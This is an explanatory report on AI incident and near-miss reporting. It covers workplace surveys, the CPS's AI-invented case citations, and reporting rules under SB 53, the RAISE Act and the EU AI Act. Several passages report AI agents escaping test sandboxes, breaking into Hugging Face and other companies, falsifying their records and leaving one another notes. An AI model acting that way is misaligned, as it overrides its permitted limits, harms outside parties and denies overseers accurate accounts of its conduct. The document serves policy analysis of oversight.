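Most people who see an AI error work for a deployer and have never met a safety researcher. In September 2026, the IT software company GoTo published a survey of 1,250 office workers and 1,250 IT decision-makers in ten countries. It found that 83% feared blame or dismissal over an AI mistake. *Employees fear blame over AI mistakes, survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports this as the share of employees, while IT Brew's *How to build a strong AI culture* reports it as the share of workers and IT leaders combined.

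Among employees, 31% felt an unspoken pressure to trust AI and keep quiet about its mistakes, and 14% had reported an AI error to a manager who told them to stay quiet. The 14% may be the most worrying result, because it describes what managers did rather than how employees felt. If it is a share of all employees, the share among those who reported errors must be higher. If half of employees had reported one, it would be 28%.

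GoTo has an interest in these findings, because a company worried about AI mistakes may buy tools and training to manage them. The 83% also combines blame with dismissal, and some blame is fair, such as when a worker sends a client an AI-invented figure without checking it.

Fear does not seem to make people careful, though. In the survey, 55% of employees said they don't always check AI output, even for high-stakes tasks, and 43% had used output despite thinking it was poor or suspecting it contained errors. In hospitals, an AI scribe's error can be recorded as the doctor's. The survey suggests that human mistakes are also attributed to AI, since 17% of employees had blamed it for a mistake of their own. An organisation that counts "AI errors" from staff reports may therefore be counting some human ones.

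### The Crown Prosecution Service's invented cases

In England, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had a near miss in the High Court while opposing two people's appeals against extradition to Romania. A CPS document cited two cases that did not exist. A junior barrister then repeated them in a second document, and nobody noticed the error when the court considered whether to let the appeals proceed. By February 2026 the CPS had stopped relying on the cases, but the written argument it filed that month did not explain why, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026).

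The errors came to light before the hearing and did not affect the judgment. The CPS told the court that AI had probably invented the cases but that the "operative cause" was human error, because the reviewing lawyer had not checked the document properly. Rowe reports in *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* that the CPS reviewed 78 other cases linked to the same lawyer, found no concerns, and considered the risk of a repeat low. The judge accepted its apology in July.

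An article on Apolitical, a website for public servants, calls this response proportionate but too narrow. Reviewing one lawyer's cases can show whether that lawyer repeated the error, but not whether other lawyers are using AI in the same way or whether a planned check would catch the next invented case before a sceptical reader did.

The arithmetic supports this argument. Suppose that every CPS lawyer, including this one, files an invented citation in one case out of 500. The chance that a review of 78 cases finds none is

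(1 − 1/500)⁷⁸ ≈ 86%.

The check was therefore likely to find nothing even if the problem existed across the whole organisation. Checking one case from each of 78 lawyers would have been no better at detecting such a rare error, but it would have tested for an organisation-wide problem. A program that compared every citation with a legal database would be better than either method, because it could check all the cases.

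Later in the year, a senior prosecutor cited another non-existent ruling in a dispute over whether to prosecute a child. The citation probably came from an AI-generated summary in an internet search, according to UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*. The prosecutor said she had meant a real ruling from 15 years earlier. Two judges called this explanation unsatisfactory. The CPS carried out another internal review and reminded staff to take case law only from reliable sources.

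Two cases don't show how common the problem is, but the second undermines the CPS's description of the first as an isolated incident. A reminder would also count as a weak action on the scale used to grade hospitals' responses, because it depends on a busy lawyer remembering it.

### Can a blameless review hold leaders to account?

Blameless post-mortems are meant to avoid explanations like the CPS's, which emphasises one lawyer's failure to check. But if these reviews attribute every failure to "the system", the people who designed it and set its budget may never have to answer for their choices.

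California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which the company attributed to a rare combination of factors. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the breach was the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and has refused to give investigators details of every incident it knows about.

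OpenAI's conduct adds to the suspicion. It fired three researchers over their handling of information but has not said who approved the 7 July restart of its hacking tests. It may have disciplined someone privately for the restart, but from what staff can see, the company punishes talking to the wrong person more heavily than restarting a dangerous test.

James Reason's just culture is a good reply if the organisation applies it at every rank. An on-call engineer who misreads an ambiguous alert has probably made an honest mistake. An executive who is clearly warned that nobody is monitoring the tests, has the time and money to fix this, and still tells staff to carry on has much less excuse. A review that applies this standard consistently will often be harder on leaders than on junior staff. Blaming an individual can protect leaders. After the CPS named the reviewing lawyer's failure as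 the cause, its managers had less need to explain why one person's check was the main safeguard.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as reckless, and staff have to trust that person. OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and imposed the penalty, without publishing its evidence. It could ask someone independent to examine that evidence in confidence and state whether safety advocacy or contact with METR had contributed to the dismissals. That would protect the company's secrets, and the remaining staff would not have to rely on rumour.

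Aviation separates learning from punishment by sending pilots' reports to NASA rather than the FAA. A lawsuit against a company can create a similar separation, because a court can penalise the company without anyone punishing the engineer who described what went wrong. But the company then takes a legal risk by being candid. The attorney general's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" before the breach resembles what the company had conceded in August, and its lawyers may advise it to concede less next time. Regulators can reduce this risk by treating concealment as worse than the original error. Cruise's 2024 admission to federal prosecutors concerned its false report about the San Francisco crash, not the crash itself.

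## Laws and databases for reporting AI incidents

Cruise could be penalized for a false report because federal rules required it to report crashes. California officials said OpenAI had no duty under the state's AI law to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. The main laws on AI incidents deal mostly with serious harm, so few near misses would reach the authorities through them.

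| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Would a near miss count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Only if a model deceives its developer in a dangerous way |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | As in California |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | National regulators | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
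| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Only as background to a serious incident |

In California and New York, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws:

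- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

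The attack on Hugging Face was the kind that worried California's legislators, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. But it caused no known deaths or injuries, and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion, so only the fourth form could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This reading seems too broad, because OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking, not to see whether models would deceive their developer. Some agents had tried to falsify their records, so OpenAI could arguably have reported the case if it thought this showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

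The state disagreed. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later added that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed also fell outside SB 53. The best early warning, the notes that OpenAI's agents left one another in May, was even further from meeting the threshold.

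The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have covered much more. It counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and any loss of control that caused financial loss or property damage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It also counted deception of the developer without requiring proof of a greater catastrophic risk. Under that draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. By September, in response to opponents, legislators had limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm", in the words of the committee's September analysis. They had also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

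New York adopted California's definition but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, this period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the deadline as a marked departure from California's law. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so if the breach met the definition, New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's on 4 August.

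Officials in California and New York could still learn of a precursor from the summaries that large developers must regularly send them, by default every three months, on how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. In California, developers submit these confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A candid developer could mention agents that kept finding ways onto the internet, but each developer decides what its assessment covers. The public cannot obtain the summaries or the incident reports through public-records requests. California will publish anonymised totals of incident reports each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the incident reports will have.

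### The European Union and its research exemption

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses. For high-risk systems, the deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for the rest.

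OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a voluntary code of practice that details what developers of the most capable general-purpose models should do. The code adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which might well include the attack on Hugging Face. Under the code, a company reporting a serious incident should also include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. This is useful to an investigator, but the company reports these near misses only after the harm they might have helped to prevent.

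It is uncertain whether the Act applied to OpenAI's tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. This exemption fits the prototype behind most of the attack well, because OpenAI never intended to release it. It fits GPT‑5.6 Sol poorly, since OpenAI described only the prototype as pre-release. Apollo Research argues that the Act can also apply once a company deploys a system internally. On that view, the prototype would have lost its exemption if OpenAI's staff had used it for their ordinary work, but not if they had only tested it.

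The EU AI Act's research exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this term refers to temporary tests outside the laboratory, with human participants and approval from the authorities. The definition is written for planned tests. A company that wants to try a system on the public may therefore need permission, while one whose test reaches the public by accident could argue that it was still doing exempt research. The exemption makes sense for experiments that endanger nobody outside the laboratory, which is no longer true once an agent breaks into another company's systems.

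An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the breach, but KQED's account doesn't name any of them. KQED also notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. The law can therefore require a company hacked by an AI agent to disclose the breach publicly without requiring the agent's developer to disclose anything.

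### What public databases can record

Public databases accept many events that the laws leave out. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone and covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, limits incidents to actual harm but has a separate category, the AI hazard, for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Its monitor finds cases by searching the news. The AIAAIC Repository includes potential harm, but only if the event "becomes public".

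All three depend on somebody noticing an event and making it known. Nobody noticed Anthropic's break-ins of April 2026 until late July, so none of the three could have included them before then. A permission check that stops an agent from deleting a customer database will almost never make the news. These collections are useful for learning what kinds of harm AI causes, but a rise in their totals may only mean that journalists are paying more attention.

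The entries also lack the evidence needed to find causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that voluntary databases usually exclude sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. An entry based on early news of the Hugging Face breach would have recorded the wrong motive, which outside researchers corrected only after studying the agents' transcripts.

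Even counting incidents is difficult. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or several. Anthropic's July disclosure could count as six incidents (the runs that reached real systems), three (the organisations attacked) or one (the misunderstanding that left the connection open). The right count depends on whether an analyst wants to know how many people were affected or how many faults need fixing.

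Companies' reports to investors add very little information about AI incidents. Researchers writing in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* searched US company filings for 307 AI incidents and could identify only seven, or about 2%. The companies did not necessarily hide the other 300, because filings are meant to tell investors about matters that could affect the value of their shares, and an error that causes one customer serious trouble may be trivial to a large company's finances.

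### Learning and punishment

Governments could require companies to report the evidence that databases lack, but companies will be less frank if that evidence may be used against them. Wei and Heim studied how older industries handle this problem by comparing US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices that anyone designing such a system must make.

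| Choice | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Some of each |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims, governments | Developers and the public, to a state agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the danger got | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
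| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Review, a yearly summary, possible referral |

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two usually need opposite designs. If companies send voluntary reports to an agency that can fine them, they will leave out whatever might lead to a fine. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. Fear of lawsuits may even lead companies to keep fewer records, which would leave less to learn from.

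Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting works for accountability. In research that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%. The wording of the laws mattered a great deal. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report them even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about breaches fall by 13%. SB 53's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves developers at least as much room for interpretation as those exemptions did.

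Near misses are poorly suited to mandatory reporting because they are hard to verify. An inspector can usually establish that somebody died, but may never learn that a permission check stopped an AI agent. Researchers at CSET have still proposed making near-miss reports mandatory, and some people argue that small events can reveal a danger that is serious only in aggregate. A mandate would probably reveal less than they hope, since US hospitals often fail to submit even the required reports of actual harm.

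Two separate systems would work better. Companies would have to report serious harm to a regulator that can punish them, and could report near misses voluntarily to a body that can't. Wei and Heim find wide agreement that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since nobody was hurt. Aviation already works roughly this way, with NASA collecting the voluntary reports.

Companies might not join the voluntary half of a reporting system. The US railway regulator copied aviation's system, including having NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew. Competition could make AI developers even harder to recruit. Their staff also have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

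### Does disclosure get punished?

The response to the 2026 disclosures gave companies another reason for caution. California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI and later sued it. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. On 4 December Reuters relayed a report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

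A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a penalty. OpenAI's disclosure was also only partly voluntary, since Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI. Because the break-in harmed another company, it belongs in the mandatory half of a two-part reporting system, where an investigation is normal. The subpoena to Anthropic is more worrying, because Anthropic found the attacks in its own files and could probably have kept them secret. Its treatment may discourage rivals from searching their own records.

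Some simple arithmetic shows how this could affect a company that cares only about money. Let C be the cost of an incident once regulators and the public know about it, P the extra penalty for hiding it, and q the chance that it comes out anyway. Disclosure is the cheaper choice if

q × (C + P) > C.

Suppose C is $10 million and P is $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53. The company then does better by staying silent unless the chance of discovery is above 10/11, or 91%. Restoring the $10 million fine from the earlier draft would lower this threshold to 50%. If the fine stayed at $1 million but lenient treatment reduced the cost of prompt disclosure to $2 million, the threshold would fall to 2/11, or 18%.

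These figures are invented, and companies have other motives, as Anthropic's decision shows. But the figures suggest that leniency can encourage disclosure more than a larger fine would. Near misses need the most leniency, because the law sets no penalty for hiding them and outsiders rarely find out. If one in 20 would come out anyway, disclosing one has to hurt the company less than a twentieth as much as being found out would.

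Regulators should not leave a company alone just because it confesses, or it could avoid responsibility for almost anything by publishing a blog post. Leniency should depend on a prompt and complete account, and it should not extend to harm done to outsiders. Companies that keep incidents secret must not gain immunity either. In July KQED noted that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean their models had never escaped, and Meta's case became public within weeks. A regulator that questions only the companies that have come forward encourages the rest to keep quiet. It could instead ask every large developer to search its stored transcripts, as Anthropic did, which would raise q for all of them.

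OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company that has already disclosed its worst incident has little to lose from a rule that makes its competitors do the same, but that self-interest is not an argument against the rule.

### A register of near misses

As of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. Under China's rules, companies must give users a way to report problems and must tell the government about "illegal content", which is different from a near miss involving an AI agent.

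*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, examined public evidence from 24 countries. It found relatively stable arrangements for monitoring risks in 16 countries, but for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in only six. Because the report combines incidents and near misses in one measure, fewer than six countries may share near misses. The report calls for coordinated reporting so that one organisation's findings can protect others.

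A register could start small, with a few developers, their outside testers and government institutes sharing near misses through a body that cannot fine them. If developers kept the logs and system records that Ezell and colleagues recommend, that body could follow up the most serious cases without collecting every transcript.

A register of AI incidents would also need reports from the businesses that deploy AI, because one that relies on the public to report directly will miss most of the problems people notice. In a European poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency.

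AI reporting rules could also duplicate one another. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly address this problem by allowing the states to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. Congress could therefore create a single national system for reporting harm, with a protected register alongside it, without making developers file everything several times.

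The register would have to be fast. AISI began testing Mythos 5 on 25 July 2026, one day after Anthropic learned that the model had attacked a real company. A notice sent at California's 15-day deadline would have arrived on 8 August. One sent at New York's 72-hour deadline would have arrived on 27 July, two days after AISI's tests began and one day before AISI noticed the problem itself. Only a same-day notice could have reached AISI before its tests began. Wei and Heim suggest letting companies report severe incidents briefly at first and add the details later. For a near miss, a company could first report in two sentences that a model under test has attacked a real system and that anyone testing the same model should check its internet connection.
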